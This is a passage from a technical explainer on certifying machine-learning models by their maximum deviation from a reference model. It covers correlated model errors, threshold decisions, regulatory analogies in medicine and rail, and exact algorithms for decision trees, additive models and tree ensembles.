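When AI systems write such programs, their mistakes also coincide. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed the entry tests, joint failures occurred on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected. To find the smallest circle containing three points, most of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same tests, so comparing them might reveal no difference.

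Language models share errors as well. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has described any link between the models. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when they were wrong. This is a problem for maximum deviation because a good reference and a good new model may be especially likely to share the faults that remain. One possible reason, mentioned in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways.

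These results come from programs and language models, so the percentages do not apply to credit or medical scores. But two predictive models may have even more in common if developers train them on the same records. In the IBM resignation data, some employees had contracts that required them to stay for a fixed time after IBM bought their company. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that this pattern helped predict past resignations but would not help predict future ones. If a reference model and a new model had both learned it, they would have agreed on predictions that would soon be wrong.

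A reference from another source, such as a points system based on clinical experience, is less likely to share such faults. Using several references can also help. When Ron and colleagues let programs vote in groups of three, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for the groups. Some groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their members had the same fault.

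Voting helps less when many models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on so few problems, and errors in the answer key could account for some of the failures. But Chen also proved that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. Similarly, a lender's reference models could all share a few errors even if they showed little agreement on most others.

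### How harm depends on the output

In the credit-limit example, harm grows in proportion to the score. Many models are instead used to make yes-or-no decisions, where a small change in score can cause a large jump in harm. With a threshold of 0.5, moving a score from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a rejection into an approval, and the lender could then lose the whole loan. No fixed $L$ can bound such a jump, because two scores on opposite sides of the threshold can be arbitrarily close.

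The analyst can replace the assumption about $L$ with a condition on the reference's score. Let $t$ be the threshold, let $D$ be the absolute difference, and let $B$ be an upper bound on it. If the reference's score is above $t + B$, then

$$f(x) \;\ge\; f_0(x) - B \;>\; t$$

so both models approve. If the reference's score is below $t - B$, then $f(x) \le f_0(x) + B < t$, and both reject. The decisions therefore agree wherever

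$$|f_0(x) - t| > B$$

The old debt tree returns only 0.90 and 0.20. The closer value to the threshold is 0.20, which is 0.30 away. Any replacement with a maximum deviation below 0.30 would therefore make the same decision as the old tree for every possible applicant. The income tree has a maximum deviation of 0.65, so this guarantee doesn't cover it, and it reverses the decision for two of the four groups.

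Other references return scores close to the threshold. With a bound of 0.05, the lender can rely on the model and the reference making the same decision when the reference score is below 0.45 or above 0.55, and send everyone in between to a loan officer. This works well if few applicants fall in that range, but badly if the threshold is close to 0 or 1. If a hospital scans everyone whose risk is above 1%, a bound of 0.02 allows the model and the reference to disagree about any patient whose reference risk is 3% or less, which could be most of them.

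Even far from the threshold, the condition guarantees only that the two decisions match. People often treat a score's distance from the threshold as a sign of confidence, which Varshney and Alemzadeh think is reasonable where there are many training examples. Where there are none, they call the distance "fairly meaningless", because the threshold's position there may depend entirely on the model's built-in assumptions. They recommend that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features.

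The size of $L$ also depends on whose harm the analyst counts. Varshney and Alemzadeh worked on a model for approving solar panel loans to poor households in rural India. Applicants wanted approval whether or not they could repay, the lender wanted to approve only those likely to repay, and society had an interest in equal treatment. The data included surnames, which strongly indicate religion and caste in that part of India. Using them raised the model's accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made it less fair.

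A bound on the maximum deviation can miss a small harm that falls consistently on one group. Suppose a lender's new model lowers the score of every applicant from one caste by 0.04 and leaves all other scores unchanged. The maximum deviation is 0.04, and each applicant's loss may look trivial, but the group now has a consistent disadvantage that it didn't have under the reference model. To detect this, the lender has to compare the average change in score between groups, because the maximum deviation would also be 0.04 if the model moved scores up or down by 0.04 at random.

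### Why a large deviation does not prove danger

The harm inequality gives an upper bound on harm. A large maximum deviation makes this bound high, but the model's actual harm may be well below it, or even below the reference's.

In an example from mortgage data, a reference tree gave every applicant in one leaf the same 0.652 probability of approval. A more flexible additive model gave lower scores to applicants in this leaf who had low incomes and loans that were large relative to the property's value. Wei and colleagues, who present the example, suggest that an expert might well find the resulting large deviation desirable.

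Choosing the model with the smallest maximum deviation would therefore be a mistake. An exact copy of the reference would have a deviation of zero, but it would also have all of the reference's faults. A useless model can also do well by this measure. The old debt tree gives scores of 0.2 and 0.9, so a model that gives every applicant 0.55 has a maximum deviation of 0.35 from it. That is smaller than the income tree's maximum deviation, even though the model cannot tell one applicant from another.

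Wei and colleagues reject this use of the measure, but they find it informative alongside accuracy. On the Adult Income data, making models more complex at first raised accuracy with little or no increase in maximum deviation. Beyond some point, accuracy stopped improving while maximum deviation kept rising. They consider this second stage undesirable because it suggests growing safety risks without any gain in accuracy. That is a sensible reason to prefer the simpler of two equally accurate models, or at least to ask for an explanation of the more complex one.

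### Worst case and average

Suppose the lender's applicants are now more alike than before: 97% have low debt and a high income, and each of the other three groups makes up 1%. The average deviation between the old debt tree and the new income tree is

$$0.97 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.60 + 0.01 \times 0.65 + 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.062$$

The maximum deviation is still 0.65, more than ten times as large.

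The average deviation also depends on who applies. If the lender starts advertising to young doctors, who may have high incomes and heavy student debts, the high-debt, high-income group could grow to 40% of applicants. If the other 60% were in the low-debt, high-income group, the average deviation would rise to 0.29, even though neither tree had changed. The maximum deviation is the largest average that any mix of applicants could produce, which occurs when every applicant has an input where the two trees differ most.

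One objection to maximum deviation is that it is too cautious. No lender will serve only high earners with heavy debts, and a manager who rejected every model with a large maximum deviation might keep an old one that does more harm overall. Wei and colleagues say that the high values they found on the Adult Income data may partly reflect such caution. They nevertheless leave likelihood out of the measure because the data often give no warning of harmful outputs.

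The reply is convincing where data are scarce and individual errors are serious. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that a model may make only a few predictions in practice, so the harm it does can be much greater than its long-run average suggests. Good average performance over a million patients is little reassurance to a surgeon who uses the model on 30. The reply is less convincing for applications like online advertising, where companies can train on billions of examples and test on millions of users, and a single bad output does little damage.

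Varshney and Alemzadeh describe training methods that guard against a range of possible distributions instead of a single one. An analyst can apply the same idea to deviation by assuming a limit on how much the mix of applicants might change. If the lender assumes that no group will grow to more than ten times its present share, the worst mix has 10% in each of the three small groups and 70% in the large one, and the average deviation is 0.17. This estimate is less alarming than 0.65 but more cautious than 0.062. It is only as reliable as the assumption about growth, and it is a poor guide to the harm to any one applicant.

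Excessive caution also costs less if a large maximum leads to an investigation instead of a rejection.

### Comparison with accepted systems in medicine and transport

Regulators and engineers already use comparisons with a trusted system as evidence of safety. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that compared programs during operation. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough. The crew could then fly and land safely with backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' outputs differed.

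Systems that compare outputs only for the inputs that actually occur need no certification set. But they need a safe fallback for when the outputs disagree. This is easier to provide for a train, which can stop at a red signal, than for a doctor facing an urgent decision. Assessors who search for the maximum deviation look for disagreements before anyone relies on the new model.

In the United States, a manufacturer can bring many medical devices to market by showing *substantial equivalence* to a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology is different, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the older one. Wei and colleagues suggest that when a manufacturer updates an AI device, a small maximum deviation from an approved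 model could serve as evidence of equivalence. A small deviation would be relevant but not enough by itself, because the legal test concerns safety and effectiveness and sets no limit on how far two devices' outputs may differ for one patient.

Since Wei and colleagues wrote, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set out a way to approve some changes in advance. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to devices with AI software. The plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. Vecchione reported the same of an earlier version in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one, according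 to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). Some changes still require a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties.

A manufacturer could make maximum deviation one of the checks in such a plan, for example by promising that no retrained version will differ from the FDA-authorised version by more than 0.05 for any patient. If each version instead only had to stay within 0.05 of the previous one, ten updates could move a patient's score by as much as 0.50, enough to take it from 0.90 to 0.40. Comparing every update with the authorised version prevents this drift.

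The FDA's rules may change again. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI is among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. For devices built on generative AI, the agency has suggested a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that this is a proposal for discussion, not a policy. The approach would suit systems that write free text, for which a deviation function is hard to define.

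The closest parallel to the reasoning behind maximum deviation is in European railway law. EU Regulation 402/2013, which governs risk assessment for significant changes to the railway, allows a company to justify a new system by comparing it with a *reference system*. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval in the country concerned, have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, and work under similar operating and environmental conditions. Where the new system differs from the reference, the company must show that it is at least as safe by using another reference system, following recognised codes of practice, or estimating the risk explicitly.

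These conditions are stricter than any that Wei and colleagues set for a reference model. A lender that had used a decision tree for years could not treat it as a reference until it had also passed a review by today's standards. A hospital that wanted to assess a new model for women could not rely on a reference that doctors had used only for men. It would first need evidence that the reference is safe for women, because without that evidence a small difference between the models would be no reason to trust either.

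## Exact computation for decision trees, linear models and additive models

Any proven upper limit on the deviation is enough to bound the harm, but for decision trees, linear models and additive models, an analyst can often compute the maximum deviation exactly. Wei and colleagues use the structure of these models to cut the search to a manageable number of calculations. Trying every input would be impractical, since 20 features with 10 possible values each allow $10^{20}$ combinations.

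### Two decision trees

An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so each of its leaves is a *box*, meaning all inputs whose numerical features fall within given ranges and whose categorical features fall within given sets of categories. The overlap between a leaf of one tree and a leaf of another is also a box, and both trees' outputs are constant inside it. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) uses this to prove that the inputs on which two trees disagree form a collection of separate boxes. The analyst therefore needs to compute only one deviation for each overlapping pair of leaves, as in the table of four loan groups.

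Two leaves overlap if every feature has at least one value that both leaves allow. If the certification set $C$ is a box, the pair counts if every feature has a value that both leaves and the box allow. If $C$ is a union of balls and distance is the largest change in any feature, each ball is also a box, and the pair counts if its overlap intersects at least one ball.

Wei and colleagues represent the result as a *bipartite graph*, which has two groups of nodes and edges only between the groups. One group contains the $L$ leaves of the assessed tree and the other the $L_0$ leaves of the reference tree. An edge joins two leaves if some input in $C$ belongs to both. If $E$ is the set of edges, and $y_l$ and $y_{0m}$ are the outputs of leaf $l$ and leaf $m$, then

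$$\max_{x \in C} D(f(x), f_0(x)) = \max_{(l,m) \in E} D(y_l, y_{0m})$$

Their Proposition 1 states that this takes $|E|$ evaluations of $D$, one per edge. There are at most $L \times L_0$ edges, so a tree with 50 leaves and a reference with eight need no more than 400 evaluations, however many features there are. The overlap tests add up to one comparison per feature for each pair of leaves. The proposition slightly sharpens a result from *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019). That result covers ensembles of any size, and for two trees with up to $n$ leaves each, it gives a computation time of order $n^2$.

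Suppose the lender considers a third tree that gives 0.88 for debt ratios up to 30%. Above 30%, it gives 0.70 for high incomes and 0.35 for low ones. The reference is still the old debt tree, which gives 0.90 for ratios up to 40% and 0.20 above that. The two trees form six pairs of leaves, but the leaves in one pair have no applicants in common.

| Leaf of the third tree | Deviation where debt is up to 40% | Deviation where debt is above 40% |
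|---|---|---|
| Debt up to 30% (0.88) | 0.02 | No overlap |
| Debt above 30%, high income (0.70) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Debt above 30%, low income (0.35) | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The maximum deviation is 0.55, for people with low incomes and debt ratios between 30% and 40%. Neither tree has a leaf for exactly this group, so someone who read the two trees separately could easily miss it. The calculation also gives the deviation for every other overlap. The second largest is 0.50, for high earners with heavy debts.

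An earlier method finds the overlaps by running both trees in parallel. *An Approach to Evaluating Learning Algorithms for Decision Trees* (2020) combines two trees into a "distinguishing tree", which records the feature values met so far in either one. The original trees are equivalent exactly when no path through the combined tree ends in a difference between their outputs.

Proposition 1 places no conditions on $D$, so it also covers circular quantities and models with several outputs. It also applies to lists of if-then rules that each test a single feature, because such a list is a lopsided tree with one leaf per rule, including the default at the end.

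However, the overlap test fails for *oblique* trees, which split on weighted sums of features. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) describes their leaves as polytopes, shapes whose flat sides can slant. Suppose two features each run from 0 to 1, and one tree has a leaf where their sum is below 0.9 while the other has a leaf where it is above 1.1. No input belongs to both leaves, but both leaves allow values between 0.1 and 0.9 on each feature. A feature-by-feature comparison would wrongly count them as overlapping, and the calculated maximum could be too high.

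Wei and colleagues leave out oblique trees, but the formula would still hold for them because both outputs are still constant on each overlap. If all the features are numerical, the analyst can check whether each pair of leaves overlaps using linear programming, a standard way to test whether a set of linear conditions has a solution. This takes more computation per pair than comparing ranges.

### An additive model and a reference tree

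An additive model has the form

$$f(x) = g^{-1}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j)\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is the function applied to that feature. The *link function* $g$ sets the scale on which the model adds the values $f_j(x_j)$. For models that predict probabilities, $g$ is usually the log-odds, and $g^{-1}$ converts the sum back to a probability. Wei and colleagues require $g$ to be increasing, so that a larger sum always gives a higher output.

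The output of such a model can change with every feature, so it may have no leaves to compare. But within one leaf of a reference tree, the reference's output is a constant, $y_0$. The analyst only has to find how far the additive model can get from that constant, and for this the largest and smallest sums are enough. For a set of inputs $S$, write

$$M_+(f, S) = \max_{x \in S} \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j), \qquad M_-(f, S) = \min_{x \in S} \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j)$$

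Proposition 2 says that if the reference returns $y_0$ everywhere in $S$, then

$$\max_{x \in S} D(f(x), y_0) = \max\left\{ D\left(g^{-1}(M_+(f,S)), y_0\right),\; D\left(g^{-1}(M_-(f,S)), y_0\right) \right\}$$

The proof relies on the condition that $D$ never decreases as the assessed output moves away from the reference output. If an input in $S$ has an output at or above $y_0$, the input with the largest sum has an output at least as high, and so a deviation at least as large. If the output is below $y_0$, the input with the smallest sum has a deviation at least as large. The maximum deviation over $S$ is therefore reached at one of these two inputs. With a measure that breaks the condition, such as one for wind direction, the maximum could be at an input whose sum is between the smallest and largest.

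To cover the whole certification set, the analyst applies the proposition to each reference leaf and keeps the largest result. This takes $2L_0$ searches, or 16 for a reference with eight leaves. If the assessed model is the tree and the reference is additive, the same method works as long as $D$ is symmetric, because swapping the models then leaves the deviation unchanged.

Suppose the lender tries an additive model instead of a new tree, with the old debt tree as the reference. A debt ratio up to 40% adds 1.0 to the log-odds, and a higher one subtracts 1.5. A high income adds 0.5, and a low income subtracts 0.5.

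| Debt ratio | Income | Sum (log-odds) | Additive model | Reference tree | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | High | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.90 | 0.082 |
| Up to 40% | Low | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.90 | 0.278 |
| Above 40% | High | −1.0 | 0.269 | 0.20 | 0.069 |
| Above 40% | Low | −2.0 | 0.119 | 0.20 | 0.081 |

The additive model's probabilities run from 0.622 to 0.818 in the reference tree's first leaf and from 0.119 to 0.269 in the second. The maximum deviation is 0.278, for applicants with low debt and low incomes. Because this is below 0.30, the additive model makes the same decision as the reference tree for every possible applicant when the threshold is 0.5.

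### One feature at a time

With two features, the analyst could have checked all the combinations directly. The method becomes useful when there are many features, provided the set $S$ is a box. In a box, the value of one feature places no limit on the others, so the largest sum is the sum of each feature's largest contribution:

$$\max_{x \in S} \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \max_{x_j \in S_j} f_j(x_j)$$

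Here $S_j$ is the set of values that $S$ allows for feature $j$. The minimum of the sum splits in the same way. If $C$ is a box, its overlap with each reference leaf is also a box.

Suppose the lender's additive model has 10 more yes-or-no features, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. There are now 4,096 kinds of applicant, but the analyst has to look up only two values for each of the 12 features. Each new feature has little effect on its own, but together they lower the smallest sum in the low-debt leaf from 0.5 to −0.5, which is a probability of 0.378. The maximum deviation rises to 0.522, and the model now rejects some applicants whom the old tree approves.

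The split also makes it easy to see which features cause a large deviation. At the maximising input above, low income contributes −0.5 and the 10 minor features together contribute −1.0. Wei and colleagues rank features by these contributions when they examine a maximising input.

The total computation is the sum of the computation needed to search each feature, so doubling the number of similar features only doubles the total. The computation for one feature depends on the type of function.

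| Function of one feature | Values to check |
|---|---|
| Separate value for each category or whole number | Every allowed value |
| Straight line | The two ends of the allowed range |
| Steps | One value per step |
| Cubic spline (a smooth curve made of cubic pieces) | The ends of each piece and any peaks or troughs inside it |

Explainable Boosting Machines, the additive models in Wei and colleagues' experiments, use a step function for each feature. Training builds each function from many small trees that split only on that feature, so the analyst can merge them into one list of steps.

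In a linear model, each feature's contribution is always largest at an end of its allowed range, so a maximising input lies at a corner of the box. The maximum therefore depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limits of those ranges. If the certification set allows incomes up to $10 million instead of $1 million, income can contribute far more to the sum, even if nobody who earns that much will ever apply.

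When distance is measured by the largest change in any feature, each ball is a box. A union of balls is not, so Wei and colleagues search each overlap between a ball and a reference leaf separately and take the largest result. With 10,000 data points and eight leaves, there can be 80,000 overlaps, though many are empty when the radius is small.

#### When a single feature is hard to search

In *neural additive models*, each feature's function is a small neural network. People can still plot these functions, but finding their exact peaks and troughs is much harder. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that checking whether a network can reach a given output is NP-hard even if the network has only one input, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof builds a network whose first layers split a number into binary digits, so that a single input can encode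 a long series of yes-or-no choices. The later layers check whether those choices solve a logic problem.

Reading the extremes off a plot is also risky, because a plot shows only sampled points. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) warn that sampling can miss a dip deep enough to reverse the whole model's decision. Their method narrows down each function's minimum with a *verifier*, a program that can prove statements about every input in a range. The method starts with a lower and an upper limit for the minimum, and the verifier checks whether the function always stays above the midpoint. If it does, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit; otherwise, it becomes the new upper limit.

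This method was developed to explain individual predictions, but it can also bound the maximum deviation. If the limits for each feature start 4 log-odds units apart, 12 rounds of halving bring them within about 0.001 of each other. For a model with 20 features, the smallest sum is then known to within 0.02. A change in log-odds changes the probability by at most a quarter as much, so the error in probability is at most 0.005. The analyst can repeat the process for the largest sum. Adding up the outer limits gives a valid upper bound on the deviation, even without the exact extremes.

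### Two additive models

If both models are additive and the deviation depends only on the difference between their sums, the analyst does not need to divide the inputs into leaves. The difference is itself additive:

$$f(x) - f_0(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(f_j(x_j) - f_{0j}(x_j)\right)$$

Two searches over the whole certification set, one for the largest difference and one for the smallest, are then enough:

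$$\max_{x \in C} D(f(x), f_0(x)) = \max\left\{ D\left(M_+(f - f_0, C)\right),\; D\left(M_-(f - f_0, C)\right) \right\}$$

This needs two further assumptions. First, the analyst must compare the sums themselves, such as log-odds, before any conversion. Second, $D$ must depend only on $y - y_0$, which Wei and colleagues call Assumption 2. The absolute difference satisfies the second assumption, but a percentage difference does not.

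The split fails if the models' outputs are converted to probabilities first, because the same difference in log-odds can be a large or a tiny difference in probability. Suppose a lender has an old model and a new one, and both start from log-odds of zero. The old model adds 4.0 for existing customers and ignores income. The new model adds 4.5 for existing customers and 1.0 for high incomes.

| Applicant | Old model (log-odds) | New model (log-odds) | Difference in log-odds | Difference in probability |
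|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customer, low income | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New customer, high income | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.231 |
| Existing customer, low income | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Existing customer, high income | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.014 |

In log-odds, being an existing customer always adds 0.5 to the difference and a high income adds 1.0, so the maximum is 1.5 and we can maximise over each feature separately. In probabilities, a high income changes the difference a lot for new customers but hardly at all for existing ones, because both models already give existing customers an approval probability close to 1. The best value for one feature now depends on the other, and the maximising input changes from existing customers with high incomes to new customers with high incomes.

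Wei and colleagues leave open whether other assumptions would make the problem manageable. A lender that cares about probabilities can still get an upper bound from the log-odds result. If the largest absolute difference in log-odds is $M$, the difference in probability is largest when the two log-odds lie at equal distances on either side of zero, so it cannot exceed

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-M/2}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{M/2}} = \tanh\left(\frac{M}{4}\right)$$

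For $M = 1.5$ the bound is 0.358, but the true maximum is 0.231. The bound is too high here because the applicants with the largest difference in log-odds have log-odds far from zero.

### Linear models and sets that are not boxes

Some features constrain each other. For example, an applicant's credit card debt cannot exceed their total debt. The certification set is then no longer a box, and the features can no longer be optimized separately, because the best value for one may rule out the best value for another.

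For linear models, the maximum deviation can be computed efficiently over many such sets. The set only has to be *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The rule about credit card debt leaves the set convex, as does restricting it to one leaf of a reference tree. Standard methods can then efficiently find the largest or smallest value of a linear sum over the set. The same methods apply when both models are linear, because their difference is also linear.

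For a ball around a data point $x_i$, there is even a formula. If $w$ is the vector of weights on the numerical features, then

$$\max_{\|x - x_i\|_p \le r} w^\top x = w^\top x_i + r\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Suppose the weights are 0.8 for income and −0.6 for debt, and the radius is 0.5. The sum can rise by 0.70 if the radius limits the change in each feature separately ($p = \infty$), by 0.50 if it limits the straight-line distance ($p = 2$), and by 0.40 if it limits the total change ($p = 1$). The formula applies when the whole ball lies inside one reference leaf. If a leaf boundary cuts through the ball, the analyst has to use a general method for convex problems.

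Some rules make the set non-convex. One example is the rule that an applicant's debt ratio equals debt payments divided by income. If two applicants each pay $10,000 a year and earn $20,000 and $100,000, their ratios are 50% and 10%. A convex set would also contain the point halfway between them, which has payments of $10,000, an income of $60,000 and a ratio of 30%. But $10,000 is 17% of $60,000, so no applicant can have these values.

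When a set is too hard to search, Wei and colleagues suggest searching the smallest box that contains it, which gives an upper bound on the maximum deviation. The box spans each feature's lowest to highest value in the set. If the input that maximises the deviation over the box is also in the original set, the bound is exact.

Otherwise the upper bound can be far too high. In the earlier example of an additive model with two features, if nobody with low debt and a low income can apply, the true maximum deviation drops to 0.082, for people with low debt and high incomes. But the smallest box around the three remaining groups also contains the missing group, so the upper bound is still 0.278.

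The analyst can avoid this here by dividing the certification set by reference leaf before enclosing the pieces in boxes. The set's overlap with the reference's low-debt leaf contains only people with high incomes, and its overlap with the high-debt leaf contains both income groups. Each overlap is already a box, so searching them separately gives exactly 0.082. In general, dividing first gives a bound that is at least as good, and often better.

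Wei and colleagues mention another way to relax the requirement. If only a few features constrain each other, the analyst can search those together and the rest separately. Two linked features with 10 values each take up to 100 checks instead of 20, which is manageable, but six such features could take a million.

### Interactions between features

Many additive models also include *interactions*, functions of two or more features at once. For instance, a model might penalise heavy debt more when income is low. Wei and colleagues switched interactions off in their experiments so that they could split the computation into single features. Interactions in a reference tree don't prevent this split, because the tree's output is still constant within each leaf.

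If no feature appears in more than one function, the analyst can search each group of interacting features separately and still get the exact maximum. The trouble starts when functions share a feature. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, give an example with three yes-or-no features. One function uses features 1 and 2, and another uses features 2 and 3. With features 1 and 3 held at "yes", the functions return these values:

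| Feature 2 | First function | Second function | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Yes | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is 1 in both cases. But searching the functions separately gives a smallest sum of −4 and a largest of 6, because each search can use a different value for feature 2. If these sums were log-odds and the reference returned a probability of 0.70, the true deviation would be 0.031, while the separate searches would give an upper bound of 0.682. Such a bound can't be too low, because the searches cover every real input, but it is much too high to be useful.

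One remedy is to fix the shared feature at each of its values in turn. The functions then no longer depend on each other, so the analyst can search them separately and keep the best result. In the example, this takes two rounds and gives the exact answer. But each additional shared feature the analyst has to fix multiplies the number of rounds, and 20 yes-or-no features would need about a million. If interactions link most of the features, the problem is NP-hard in general, and the analyst may have to settle for bounds.

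## Upper and lower bounds for tree ensembles and black-box models

A tree ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of its trees, so it behaves like an additive model whose functions share features. Searching each tree separately can therefore give an upper bound that is far too high. Suppose an ensemble adds up two trees that test the same feature, $x$. Tree A returns 1 when $x$ is at most 5 and 0 otherwise, and Tree B does the reverse. Adding the largest output of each tree gives an upper bound of 2, but no input reaches both leaves that return 1, so the ensemble's output is always 1. If the reference model also returns 1 everywhere, the maximum deviation is 0, while the separate searches give an upper bound of 1.

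An analyst who can read the trees can lower the upper bound by ruling out impossible combinations of leaves. With a black-box model, the analyst has no leaves to compare, so an upper bound has to come from other knowledge about the model.

### How leaf combinations multiply

Every input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, and together these leaves determine the ensemble's output. In principle, the analyst could check every combination of leaves, as when comparing two single trees. With eight leaves per tree, two trees have 64 combinations, three have 512, and 100 have $8^{100}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

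Most of these combinations are impossible because their leaves place contradictory conditions on the same feature. The analyst can count the possible ones by cutting each feature at every threshold that any tree uses, as Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) do in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*. The ensemble's output is constant within each resulting cell. A tree with eight leaves has seven splits, so 100 such trees have up to 700 thresholds. Two features with 350 thresholds each give $351^2$ cells, or about 123,000, which a computer can check quickly, but 10 features with 70 thresholds each give $71^{10}$, or about $3 \times 10^{18}$.

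*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* gives a general limit of the same kind. For $K$ trees with up to $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, exact verification takes time of order

$$\min\{n^K, (2Kn)^d\}$$

This is manageable with few trees or few features, but practical ensembles often have many of both.

Nobody is likely to find a method that is fast for every ensemble. Vidal and Schiffer proved in 2020 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a single decision tree is equivalent to a given ensemble, meaning that both give the same output for every input (reported in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry, 2026). For two single trees, the same question takes only polynomial time. If the deviation function is zero only for equal outputs, the maximum deviation over all inputs is zero exactly when the models are equivalent, so computing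 the maximum is at least as hard as deciding equivalence.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many real ensembles are easier. One option is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a general method for problems with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Vidal and Ferry report that the best MILP solvers are now between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s because of better algorithms and hardware. Other methods use how the leaves overlap.

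### A graph of overlapping leaves

For two trees, the bipartite graph in the previous section has an edge for each pair of overlapping leaves. Wei and colleagues extend this to an ensemble of $K$ trees and a reference tree. Their graph has a node for every leaf of all $K+1$ trees and an edge between any two leaves that overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so no edge joins them.

A *clique* is a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge. A clique with one leaf from each tree corresponds to a region of the input space where every tree's output is constant, so the analyst can compute the deviation there with a single evaluation. If $D(S)$ is the deviation for clique $S$, then

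$$\max_{x} D(f(x), f_0(x)) = \max_{S} D(S)$$

where $S$ runs over all cliques with $K+1$ leaves. Wei and colleagues took this idea from *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, which applies it to a single ensemble.

If every two leaves in a group overlap, all of them share a common region, because leaves are boxes. The same is not true of circles, since three circles can overlap in pairs without having a point in common. On each numerical feature, a leaf allows a range of values. If every two ranges overlap, the highest of their lower limits is below the lowest of their upper limits, and the values in between belong to all the ranges. This holds for each feature, so the leaves have a box in common.

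The argument does not work for sets of categories. Suppose loans can be for a car, a house or a business, and three leaves in different trees allow "car or house", "house or business" and "car or business". Each pair of leaves has a purpose in common, but no purpose fits all three. With one-hot encoding, the three leaves share a box, but every purpose column in that box is 0, which does not describe any loan. The search therefore needs an extra rule that exactly one purpose column is 1. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, used such a rule when they searched a football model for the actions most likely to lead to a goal, because each action has exactly one type, such as a pass or a shot.

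Wei and colleagues also shrink the graph by removing every leaf that lies entirely outside the certification set. If the set is a union of balls around data points, they check that all the leaves in a clique meet the same ball, since otherwise the region where the leaves overlap could fall in a gap between balls.

The same graph works for *rule ensembles*, which add up the values of many if-then rules. Each rule becomes a lopsided tree with one more leaf than the rule has conditions.

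### Searching with bounds

Listing every clique would take too long, so the search builds them one leaf at a time and drops partial cliques that cannot lead to the maximum.

1. Choose a leaf of the reference tree.
2. Add a leaf from a tree that has none yet. It must share a region with all the leaves chosen so far.
3. For each remaining tree, find the highest and lowest outputs among the leaves that are compatible with the chosen ones. Combine these with the chosen outputs to get the highest and lowest scores that the ensemble could return. The larger of the two deviations from the reference is an upper bound for this branch of the search.
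4. Discard the branch if its upper bound is no higher than the largest deviation found so far. Otherwise, keep adding leaves until every tree has one. The deviation of a complete clique is a lower bound on the maximum, because real inputs reach those leaves.

The upper bound in step 3 is valid because the calculated range of scores is never too narrow. The range may be too wide, since the remaining leaves have to fit the choices already made but not each other. Checking only the two ends of the range is enough because of the earlier condition that $D$ never decreases as the scores move apart.

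Suppose the lender's new model is the average of three trees, and the reference is still the old debt tree.

| Tree | Condition | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | High income | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Tree 2 | Debt ratio up to 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Tree 3 | Debt ratio up to 60% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Reference tree | Debt ratio up to 40% | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Tree 3 has learned, oddly, to give higher scores to people with more debt. The search starts with the two leaves of the reference tree and always continues with the branch that has the highest upper bound.

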